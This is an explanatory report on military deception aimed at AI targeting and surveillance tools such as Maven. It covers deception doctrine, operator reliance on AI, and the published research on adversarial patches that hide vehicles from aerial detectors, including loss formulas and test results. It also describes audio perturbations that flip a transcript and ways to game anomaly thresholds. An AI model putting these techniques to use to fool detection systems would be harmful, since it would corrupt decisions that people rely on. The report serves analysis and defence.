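# Deception operations that target the gap between operators and their AI tools

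## AI tools in military and intelligence work, and how military deception operates

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI tools to search drone footage, radio intercepts, reports and databases. Operators, who may be analysts, drone pilots or commanders, then judge or act on the results. The operator forms a situational picture, an account of what is present, where it is and what it is doing, and the tool produces one too. The two pictures can differ, and an adversary can deceive by causing such a difference or exploiting one that already exists.

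One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, while about 300 metres away three men were driving through the village. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video and other sensor data, detected their vehicle after the people watching had missed it. No adversary had caused this gap between the operators and their tool. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the men. The third, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR that they were driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike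 became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so the account of what the software did rests on her reporting.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside or why they are on that road. People had to judge that at night during a raid.

### From a sensor to a decision

Maven has since grown into a decision support system, software that processes data and offers assessments or recommendations but leaves decisions to people. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand as elaborate decision trees. Developers now mostly train them on data. The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover these systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute this exclusion to the presumption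 that a system which only advises leaves human judgment intact.

An operator's ability to check an AI tool depends on what the operator can still see, which changes as the data is processed. When a drone films a truck parked under trees, an operator watching the feed sees the same image that the software receives. A detector, a model that finds and names objects in sensor data, then draws a box around the truck and adds a label and a score. The operator can still compare the box with the image. But armed forces collect far more footage than people can watch, which is why they bought detectors, so nobody looks at much of it until the detector returns something. A false detection at least gives an operator a reason to check the footage, but nothing prompts a check when the detector misses a truck.

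In the next step, fusion, software combines the detection with data from other sources. Wood and colleagues describe a commercial product, Palantir's MetaConstellation, that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. It uses vision models to process images and language models to process text. Users can ask it questions in plain English or set rules that trigger an alert. After fusion, the truck is a symbol on a map with some text attached. An intercepted telephone call may end up further from the original after transcription, translation and summary, and the analyst reads the summary without having heard the call.

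In an illustration by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts ask a system to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and posts by nearby civilians, then returns a ranked list of recommended targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the revised option involves a bigger blast. An authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

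By that point, the people deciding see a row in a list and a proposed course of action. The sources are attached, so they can go back to the original video, but doing so takes time. This is why Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that such systems shape a decision "before the human enters it".

### How a detector learns

To build a detector, developers gather many images in which people have marked and named the objects. The model starts as a long list of arbitrary numerical settings that together turn an image into a label and a score. For each example, a training program measures the error in the model's label against the human one, then adjusts every setting slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many examples, the settings usually produce the right label. According to Shabibi, the developers of Maven's first models used thousands of hours of drone footage from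 Somalia.

In this procedure the model learns only from labeled examples, so it can lower its error by using any pixel pattern that tends to accompany the label "truck", such as the texture of a tarpaulin or the length of shadows at the hour when the drones usually flew. If most of the trucks in the training footage stood on pale sand, pale sand becomes evidence for a truck. A person ignores the sand, knowing what trucks are for and that they also drive on grass. As long as the test footage comes from the same place as the training footage, the shortcut works and the test results look good.

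An AI tool may perform worse in places that look different from those in its training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images. If its developers trained it on images of Houston, it would not necessarily perform well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different from above. Probasco and colleagues warn that operators can sometimes, but not always, see that a tool's performance has dropped.

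Bad weather alone can make an AI tool much less accurate. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good conditions in 2024, but only 30 percent of the time in snow. Those figures are two years old, and later models may well do better. Still, if snow can halve a tool's accuracy, deliberate deception could reduce it even more.

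### Systems in use in 2026

Google, the Pentagon's first technology partner on Maven, pulled out in 2018 after protests over the work, and Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines feeds in one display. The Brennan Center lists its inputs as including satellites, the military's own drones and sensors, social media and information bought from data brokers. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

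Much of that growth came with the war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan for The Washington Institute, reviews the campaign's use of AI. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days, about 340 a day. Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, with Anthropic's language model Claude as an extra reasoning layer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that work that used to take hours or days took seconds with AI.

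The Army had been rehearsing this pace since 2020 in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. Twenty soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The next goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. These numbers measure output, not how often the system labelled targets correctly.

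It is less clear how much of the work in Iran Claude did. Baker (2026) argues in *Kill Chain* that the public debated the chatbot while the targeting ran on Maven, which hardly anyone was discussing. The division of labour matters to a deceiver, who would have to put something in front of a camera to mislead a vision model but would need text to mislead a language model.

On the first morning of the war, American forces hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Baker puts it between 175 and 180. Press reports have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had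 recommended the site, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so AI's role remains unsettled.

Iran did not deceive anyone in any of these accounts. But if the reports are right, an outdated database record led to a strike, and none of the people who could have stopped it did. A false record planted by an enemy could have the same effect, although planting one is harder than letting a record go out of date. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make this more likely.

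Other states have comparable tools, but less is publicly known about them. Israel has for years used systems called Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets. According to the Brennan Center, media investigations found that Israeli forces in Gaza did not sufficiently corroborate these recommendations, partly because analysts were under heavy pressure to approve them quickly. Probasco and colleagues report that China's military has sought decision-making software for battalion and company commanders, and that the Chinese company StarSee offers a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) also counts Russia among the adopters and says that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

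### How military deception works

Military deception doctrine is much older than AI tools, but it can accommodate them. The main American statement of it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, defines military deception as "actions executed to deliberately mislead" an adversary's decision-makers, causing them to take, or not take, specific actions that help the deceiver's mission. Under this definition, a deception fails if an enemy commander believes the false story but acts no differently.

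Planners therefore work through three questions, which the Joint Chiefs shorten to "see, think, do": does the target see the event, does it conclude that the event is real, and what does it then do or not do? A typical objective would be for the enemy to keep its armoured reserve out of reach of the main attack for the first 36 hours.

The deception target is the person with the authority to give that order. Information reaches the target through conduits, which are channels such as sensors, radio intercepts and news sites. The Department of the Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) states that the enemy's surveillance and reconnaissance is normally a conduit and not the target. A conduit may include filters, which are any points that condense, combine or slant the information. By this definition, a staff officer who condenses twelve reports into a paragraph is a filter, as are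 a detector and a language model that writes summaries.

Making a detector miss a tank achieves nothing militarily until a commander leaves a road undefended because of it. The Army tells planners to distinguish clearly between the intermediate conduits of a deception and its real target. That distinction is hard to maintain when an operator makes one decision every 3.6 seconds, because an operator who approves whatever arrives has left most of the decision to the filter.

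Deceivers must also deal with what the doctrine calls competing observables, which are anything the target can detect that contradicts the false story. An operator and a tool looking at the same scene can each detect one. For example, a painted pattern may hide a truck from a detector but not from an analyst who opens the video. The deceiver must then fool the analyst too, or count on the analyst not looking or on others ignoring the analyst's objections.

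The usual starting point for describing what a deceiver does with evidence is *Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1991), a reprint of a 1982 book, which divides all deception into hiding the true and showing the false. A deceiver can hide something by masking it so that it blends into its surroundings, repackaging it as something else, or dazzling, which means confusing the observer about a thing that cannot be concealed. Showing the false can mean mimicking a real object, inventing a new one, or decoying attention elsewhere. In practice the two halves need each other, since dummy tanks are of little use while the real ones stand in plain view.

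American doctrine also distinguishes confusing a target from misleading one. Ambiguity-increasing deception presents the enemy with several plausible threats at once, in the hope that a commander will hesitate or spread forces thin. Ambiguity-decreasing deception persuades the enemy of a single wrong answer and leaves the commander, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff put it, "very certain and very wrong". The Department of the Army recommends confusion against indecisive, cautious commanders. Misleading suits confident ones, but it is harder to plan because the deceiver needs detailed knowledge of how the enemy gathers and processes intelligence. The same distinction applies to detectors. An attacker can confuse an operator by making forty false tanks appear on the screen, or mislead the operator with one wrong label that has a high confidence score.

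Before the Normandy landings of June 6, 1944, the Allies did both, under a plan called Operation Bodyguard. They threatened parallel invasions through Norway and the Balkans, which gave the German command more places to worry about. Within France, they pointed to one place, the Pas-de-Calais. They knew from reconnaissance and intercepted communications that Hitler and his senior advisers already expected the attack there, where the crossing from England was shorter and air cover better, so they only had to reinforce that belief. It is generally easier to maintain a belief than to change one, which the Army manual calls Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general who encouraged his opponent's overestimate of the force he faced.

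The Allies showed the false by inventing an army group in south-east England, nominally under General George Patton, and supporting the story with dummy landing craft, staged radio traffic and reports from double agents. They also kept the real destination secret, to hide the true. German intelligence received the story through photographs, intercepts and spies, and each channel seemed to confirm the others. The plan succeeded by the doctrine's test, because the German command kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings, waiting for a second invasion.

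Jones' dilemma, another of the manual's maxims, concerns this agreement between channels. It is named after Reginald Victor Jones, a British scientific intelligence expert, and holds that deception becomes harder as the target gains channels to check, but more convincing as the deceiver controls more of them. Fusion software probably makes deception harder in some ways and easier in others. It can compare sensor data faster than any staff, so a dummy tank with no engine heat or radio traffic ought to stand out. But it also combines judgments that used to be made separately, and the six to ten systems that Maven replaced may each have given somebody a chance to reach a different answer.

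Long before AI, deceivers also manipulated operators' trust in their instruments. In early 1942 the German warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* were at Brest, in occupied France, and had to get past British radar to escape. Sudden jamming on the day of the escape would have alerted the British, so General Wolfgang Martini, the Luftwaffe's signals chief, had the radar sites jammed at the same time every day until their operators attributed the interference to atmospheric conditions. When the ships broke out on February 12, the operators noticed the interference and dismissed it.

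## How human and machine readings of the same scene come apart

In February 1942, British radar sets registered the jamming correctly, but their operators drew the wrong conclusion from it. Unlike a radar set, an AI tool produces a conclusion of its own, so the operator's conclusion and the tool's can each be right or wrong. When both are wrong, the mistake may be the same or different.

### Five cases

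Deception can lead an operator to the wrong action even when the operator and the machine both read the scene accurately. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute in 2025, cite Cannae, where Hannibal's Carthaginians destroyed a larger Roman army in 216 BCE. Hannibal put his weaker troops in the centre of his line. The Romans saw almost his whole army, took the centre for an opening and pushed into it, and his stronger infantry and cavalry closed in from both sides. A detector would have counted the same troops correctly, but the count would not have helped the Romans.

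In some cases, only the machine is wrong. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the RAND Corporation recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and added static too faint for a listener to notice. A speech-recognition model transcribed the recording as "continue forward". An analyst who works from the transcript may act on the opposite of what the enemy said. One who listens to the recording catches the error, but loses time and perhaps some confidence in the tool. The researchers had full knowledge of the model, and the method does not work reliably over the air. Slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate, a much cruder change that listeners could not hear, did more damage to a model that identifies speakers, cutting its accuracy from 82 to 32 percent.

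The machine can also misread intentions even when every detection is correct. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which players pulled forces back to calm a crisis. The human players on both sides understood the move, but the software tended to treat it as an advantage to press.

When only the person is wrong, they may dismiss the tool's correct answer. Suppose a net hides a missile launcher from the eye but not from a heat sensor, and a detector flags the warm engine. The analyst opens the ordinary video, sees trees and closes the alert. The launcher survives, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the tool raises false alarms and will probably pay less attention to its next correct alert.

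An operator and an AI tool can make the same mistake if they rely on the same false evidence. An article in War on the Rocks describes emitters that could give a bomb-carrying drone the electronic signature of an unarmed cargo plane. The tool would label it a cargo plane, an operator reading the same signals would agree, and nobody would have a reason to look again. This is the best result for the deceiver because the wrong action follows without delay or argument.

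When an analyst and a detector make different mistakes about the same object, they at least disagree. If the analyst takes an inflatable missile launcher for a real one while the detector labels it a fuel truck, the staff may send a drone to check. That takes time, and whichever of the two readings they accept is still wrong. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, go further and discuss a computer-generated image that looks like a room but contains no recognisable object. They suggest that decoys, fake signals and carefully arranged real equipment could make a battlefield just as meaningless to both people and machines.

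### How the operator settles a disagreement

A bad rule for handling conflicting evidence can do as much harm as a bad sensor. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang and colleagues studied the investigators' report on the crash to learn how systems with several sensors fail. The car's software reclassified the woman at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. A majority vote among the sensors would not have helped, because two of the three kinds had failed to detect her correctly. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and the investigators reported that this would have prevented the collision.

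An operator working with an AI tool usually has the authority to decide. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. The definition counts only disagreements because, when the two answers match, nobody can tell which one the person followed.

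A simple formula gives the combined result:

**team error = d × m + (1 − d) × h**

Here, d is the share of cases in which the operator defers to the machine, m is the machine's error rate and h is the operator's. The formula assumes that deference does not depend on who is right, so an operator who defers in 70 percent of all cases also defers in 70 percent of the cases where the machine is wrong.

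In this invented example, the person is wrong in 20 percent of cases (h = 0.20). The machine is wrong in 5 percent of cases normally (m = 0.05) and in 60 percent under attack (m = 0.60). The attack doesn't change the person's error rate.

| Share of cases in which the operator defers | Team error normally | Team error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.7 | 0.095 | 0.48 |
| d = 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.32 |

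The more deferential operator does better on ordinary days and much worse under attack. Which habit is better overall depends on a, the share of cases that the enemy attacks. The machine's average error is 0.05 + 0.55a, and the person's is 0.20. These are equal at a = 0.15 / 0.55, so deferring more is better only if the enemy attacks fewer than about 27 percent of cases.

This gives a deceiver a reason to attack rarely. If the enemy attacks one case in twenty, the operator who defers 70 percent of the time has an overall error rate of about 11 percent, against 16 percent for the sceptical operator. Deferring is therefore sensible, but it still produces the wrong answer in almost half of the attacked cases. The formula counts every error equally, although a deceiver would save the attack for when an error would do the most harm, such as the night of an offensive.

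An attack can also cause errors after it ends, by making operators distrust their tools. If an operator discovers an attack and cuts deference from 0.7 to 0.3, and the enemy then stops attacking, the team's error rate in ordinary work rises from 9.5 to 15.5 percent, an increase of almost two-thirds.

Operators can do better than the formula if they can tell which reading to believe. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the machine's errors are independent of the person's. Out of 100 attacked cases, only the machine errs in 48, only the person in 8, and both in 12. An operator who always recognised the right reading would make only the 12 shared errors, while one who blindly defers to the machine 70 percent of the time makes 48 in total. That ideal operator would follow the machine in 83 percent of disagreements normally but in only 14 percent under attack. No fixed rate of deference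 suits both conditions, so the operator has to notice when they change.

A deceiver can also reduce the benefit of good judgment by making the person and the machine err on the same cases. If the machine is wrong in every case where the person is wrong, both err in 20 of the 100 attacked cases, and even a perfect choice between their readings cannot correct those errors.

Guo and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of loss: one from relying too much or too little overall, and one from failing to recognise which recommendation is better in a particular case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the more common definitions, which judge each answer separately. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. By those definitions, an operator can begin to over-rely without changing any habit, because an enemy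 has made the advice worse. It is hard to say what d would be for a trained military analyst, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

The formula also assumes that the person has formed a judgment, as Guo and colleagues state explicitly. This assumption often fails in surveillance, where algorithms alert a person only to what they detect, as an article from the U.S. Naval Institute notes. The machine's misses then become the team's errors. Time pressure has a similar effect when the operator does look. Hughes cites psychological research in which hurried people fall back on automatic reasoning, which makes them less likely to deliberate before approving a machine's recommendation.

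### The argument that AI favours deceivers

American commanders have predicted since the 1990s that sensors and computers would soon show them everything important on a battlefield. Geist and Blumenthal, both then at RAND, expected AI to help those who hide more than those who search. They imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would coordinate decoys, false signals and the movements of real forces to confuse an enemy.

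Geist and Blumenthal argue that an army can measure its own vehicles and radio traffic as thoroughly as it likes and model how they appear to sensors, while its enemy has only partial and possibly falsified data. The army can then use machine learning to make more convincing fakes. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces false examples and another tries to tell them from real ones, and training improves both. They thought the technique could produce realistic sensor signatures of military targets as well as pictures of imaginary people. Software for spotting fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and the army can keep those scarce or mix false signals into real traffic.

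They also expected deceivers to exploit sensor fusion. If a camera, a radar and a radio direction finder each report ten objects, software must match up the reports that belong to the same object, and there are about 13 trillion possible ways to do so. Five decoys that register on all three sensors raise the number to about 1.7 × 10²⁴. Good software rejects most of these matches immediately, for instance because two reports lie too far apart, but it still has to take shortcuts. A deceiver who understands those shortcuts can arrange evidence so that they lead to the wrong answer.

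Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in a RAND report on AI and future warfare. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes information fusion as "NP-hard", a term for problems that no known method can solve quickly in every instance. Its fog-of-war machine would time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage and sometimes deliberately reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so the report develops his argument more than it independently confirms it. The study is also conceptual, and nobody has publicly tested such a machine against a capable opponent.

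Geist and Blumenthal give good reasons why deception has not already dominated war. Planners have planned it haphazardly, commanders dislike diverting troops and equipment from the fight, and a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than none. Automation addresses the haphazard planning and may make decoys easier to coordinate, but it does little to reduce the risk of exposure.

### Geist's extension to nuclear deterrence

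In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist applies the argument to nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends largely on second-strike forces, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. States put some of them on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. Several analysts fear that AI will find them by combining data from many sensors, which might tempt a state to strike first.

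*More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, gives Geist's two reasons for doubting this. First, sensor data may be false, and deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. Second, the computation needed grows faster with added data than a state can add computing power, so a calculation may locate every launcher only after the launchers have moved, which is no use to an attacker.

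Lin, who admires the book, points out a gap in the second reason. The computer science result applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may be much easier. Approximate answers also take far less computing and may be good enough if the designers' assumptions hold. Better models since 2023 have presumably made more ordinary cases solvable, but they do not help with information that no sensor collected.

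A stronger part of Geist's case is that the hider will respond. A state whose submarines are becoming easier to detect can test countermeasures on its own forces, which it knows better than the attacker does. Lin compares this with bomber crews, who responded to radar by jamming it and flying low. The attacker's task is also harder than ordinary targeting because a few surviving missiles could destroy cities. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each of 40 launchers, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 40 is 13 percent. If decoys reduce the chance of finding each launcher to 90 percent, the chance of finding all 40 falls to 1.5 percent. A modest amount of deception may therefore protect a nuclear force even where it would fail to protect a tank battalion.

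It is less clear whether this makes the world safer. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, judges that nuclear states appear less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident their second-strike forces would survive. Concealment could give them that confidence, but a government cannot easily check whether its decoys have fooled anyone, and the same techniques make the other side's forces harder to count. Geist and Blumenthal themselves expected a "more jittery world", in which states keep their forces on higher alert and suspect that efforts to build trust are another trick.

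### The argument that dependence on data is a weakness

Stephan Pikner, a US Army officer, discussed the idea of fog-of-war machines in Military Review (2021). He considered an enemy that hides its long-range missiles and radars and uses AI to turn sensor data into proposed targets. Human analysts can put an ambiguous report in context, but the software relies on correlations between measurable signatures and known targets. Pikner proposed misleading it by faking the radio emissions, heat, supply contracts and social media posts of American units that didn't exist. The enemy would switch on radars to check for these units or bring out launchers to strike them, and American forces could then find and attack the radars and launchers.

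Pikner's sharpest warning is that while an AI tool works, commanders value human analysts less, and the analysts lose practice. When the tool fails, commanders stop trusting it just when they need it most, and have only a weakened staff to fall back on. In the formula's terms, d falls after h has risen. Pikner gives no measurements. The danger is plausible, but an army can reduce it by having analysts work regularly without the tool.

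Askew and Salinas want planners to deceive enemy commanders and the algorithms that inform them at the same time, using accurate but misleading information that fits what the enemy already expects. They also propose the cruder approach of swamping the tools with false signals and unfamiliar situations until the commanders stop trusting them. The two aims can conflict, because a planner who wants the enemy to act on a tool's false answer needs the enemy to keep trusting the tool, and swamping it before the main operation would undermine that trust.

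An Australian article by Jacob Simpson, published in 2020 on the defence department's site The Forge, makes distrust the central goal. Simpson discusses a "sensing grid", a planned network that would merge sensor data into a single picture, predict the enemy's moves and recommend a response. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so an early error carries through to the commander's screen. Simpson considers the most vulnerable stage to be the one that sorts activity into normal and abnormal. If the software treats a sudden rise in transport flights as a sign of attack, an air force that knows the threshold can keep its flights just below it. The software then classifies the activity as normal, and the staff have no reason to disagree.

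Learning that threshold would require very good intelligence, and the staff might notice the preparations through another channel. Simpson also argues that one successful deception may permanently damage an enemy's trust in its AI. The article gives no evidence that the damage would be permanent, and experiments that measure how much operators rely on AI after errors are a better guide than this claim.

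### The argument that AI makes deception harder

More sensors do make some kinds of deception much harder, as Pikner concedes. A unit that switches off its radios still gives off heat and has to order food from local suppliers. He considers it almost impossible to convince an enemy who combines many kinds of data that nothing is there, so he proposes adding false targets instead of hiding real ones. The false targets must also appear real on several sensors at once.

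RAND's experiments support the sceptics' doubts about hiding objects from AI. Zhang and colleagues, again with full knowledge of the models, designed printed patterns to stop detectors from finding a Jeep in drone video. On a computer, the patterns cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers calculated that even if a pattern worked 99 percent of the time, the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video, which is enough to track it. A printed pattern would also not affect radar. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise warns that attacks from academic papers may fail in the real world, and says that ordinary hacking of an AI system is often more practical for an enemy who can get into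 the network.

Zhang and colleagues also object that some radar emitters could insert false information into a radar image and mislead both people and software, so an enemy with such equipment would have little reason to spend effort on a signal that misleads only the software. Operation Spiderweb, in 2025, fits this reasoning. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready* (Singer, 2025) recounts how Ukrainian forces hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. The trailers looked ordinary, and the operation did not depend on a pattern designed to mislead a detector. It also counts against the idea that sensors have ended surprise.

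However, a trick that fools people removes the need for a separate attack on the machine only if both rely on the same evidence. A wooden tank may fool an analyst looking at a photograph but not a detector that uses heat data, because the tank is cold. Conversely, where people review only positive detections, as in RAND's own scenario, misleading the detector is enough to hide a vehicle, and camouflage that would convince a person is unnecessary.

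The RAND study also tested only attempts to hide things, leaving decoys and floods of false detections for later work. Yet Geist and Blumenthal, and also Pikner, base much of their case on those methods, and Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that the Chinese military now trains troops to make enemy AI "chase phantoms". A decoy can fail in some frames of video and still work if it looks real long enough for somebody to fire a missile at it or spend an hour on it.

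## Patterns that make image detectors miss or misname objects

The patterns that RAND's researchers printed to hide a Jeep are adversarial patches, which are designs placed on or near an object to make a detector miss or misname it. A patch is one kind of adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err that often looks ordinary to a person. Outdoor tests of such patterns are rarer than simulations and harder to interpret, partly because the best-known test did not include a meaningless pattern of the same size for comparison.

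### How a small change lowers a score

A detector reports a box only if its score passes a threshold, such as 0.5. To remove a truck from the operator's screen, an attacker only has to lower its score from 0.9 to below 0.5.

The method resembles training, except that the attacker adjusts the image and leaves the model's settings alone. The attacker's program uses calculus to work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would lower the truck's score, and by how much. It then shifts all the pixels a little in the directions that lower the score, recalculates for the changed image, and repeats.

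Each change can be tiny because the attack alters so many pixels. In a very simple model, the score might be a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and changing any pixel by one brightness level out of 256 might move the score by 0.001. If all 10,000 changes pushed the same way, the score would move by 10, whereas random changes would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1. A person would see the same faint grain in both pictures, but the designed grain would have a hundred times the effect. Real detectors are not simple sums, but over small changes they behave enough like one for the attack to work.

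Calculating these directions exactly takes full knowledge of the model, so researchers call this a white-box attack. An attacker without that knowledge can design the pattern against a different model and hope it also works on the target.

### Making a pattern that survives the camera

Changing individual pixels requires access to the picture after the camera has taken it. A patch changes the scene itself, so it has to keep working when the truck turns, the sun moves or the drone climbs. To prepare for this, designers paste the pattern into many images at varied sizes, rotations and brightness levels, and adjust it to lower the detector's average score across them.

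A camouflage pattern can have a good average score and still fail from some angles. If it cuts the detector's score to 0.1 in nine views out of ten and leaves it at 0.9 in the tenth, the average is 0.18, but a drone that circles the vehicle will still detect it. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, attribute the poor performance of painted camouflage outside simulation to this averaging and to crude simulations of light and materials. They searched for the combinations of angle, distance and light in which the pattern worked worst and improved it for those conditions. In physical tests, their camouflage lowered a standard measure of detection by about 6 percent more than the best earlier method. Their work concerns self-driving cars, whose cameras are much closer to the target than a surveillance drone's.

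Designers also have to keep the pattern printable. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimise a sum of three terms, which they take from earlier work:

**loss = highest objectness score + δ × unprintable colours + γ × abrupt texture**

Objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object of interest. The formula uses the highest score in the image because a detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and a single surviving box would reveal the car. The second term measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest printable colour. The third adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine speckle. The weights δ and γ set how much attack strength the designer gives up for a pattern that prints well.

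Making the pattern somewhat smoother also strengthens the attack. With no penalty on abrupt changes in texture, Woo and Lee's pattern reduced objectness by 33 percent in simulation. A moderate penalty raised the reduction to about 80 percent. With a very heavy penalty, the pattern became an almost uniform block of colour and the reduction was 47 percent. Fine detail probably contributes little because it blurs when the pattern shrinks to a few pixels in an aerial image.

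### Results in simulation and outdoors

Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. In simulation, they measured the average objectness reduction rate, which is the fall in each detected car's objectness score as a share of its original score, averaged over all cars. A car whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 has a reduction of 67 percent. Outdoors, they couldn't record the same moment with and without a patch, so they used the objectness score ratio, which is the average score in video with the patch divided by the average score in video without it. The same car would have a ratio of 0.33, and a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

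The outdoor figures in Woo and Lee's paper are five years old. Their table credits *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), and every number matches that study. Du and colleagues put printed patterns on and around three real cars. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table gives the side-street results.

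| Position of the pattern | Reduction in simulation (Woo and Lee) | Same, with a random pattern | Ratio outdoors (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 0.197 to 0.343 |
| On three sides of the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 0.429 and 0.748 |
| On two sides only | 67.43% | 15.66% | not tested |

The strips worked best in simulation, but the roof patch worked best outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because strips on the ground depend on exact placement and a clear view, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. That explanation is plausible, but there are only two outdoor measurements of the strips, one per car.

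The roof patch was also less reliable than the side-street range suggests. In the car park, the ratios for the three cars were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. If a car normally scores 0.9, a ratio of 0.208 lowers its score to 0.19, well below a threshold of 0.5, but a ratio of 0.746 lowers it only to 0.67, so the detector still reports the car.

Both studies used white-box attacks on YOLOv3, a detector released in 2018. Du and colleagues justify the white-box assumption as the worst case for the defender. They add that it can be realistic, since a target may run open-source software or an attacker may obtain a copy and reverse-engineer it. They also designed each pattern for the particular street or car park where they tested it, which is easier than making one that works anywhere.

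A bigger problem is that the outdoor test compared patched cars only with bare ones. Du and colleagues found in their simulation of the car park that a random pattern on the roof reduced objectness by 51 percent, while the designed pattern reduced it by 88 percent. They didn't test a printed random pattern outdoors, so some of the outdoor effect may have come from covering the roof.

Woo and Lee's figures give another reason to suspect this. They also report mean average precision, a standard score that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false detections. The score was 56 percent on clean images, 20 percent with a random roof patch and 6 percent with a designed one. By this measure, covering the roof with any pattern caused about 36 of the 50 points lost, although Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the designed patterns. The designed pattern accounts for a larger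 share of the drop in objectness, perhaps because its designers set out to lower that number.

### How much any object on the roof would do

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared every attack they tested with an ordinary decal of the same size on the same vehicle. They worked in a simulated city with ten vehicles, designing patterns on seven and testing them on the other three in 2,534 views. The net effect of an attack is the share of vehicles lost with the designed decal minus the share lost with the ordinary one, counting only vehicles that the model had found to begin with.

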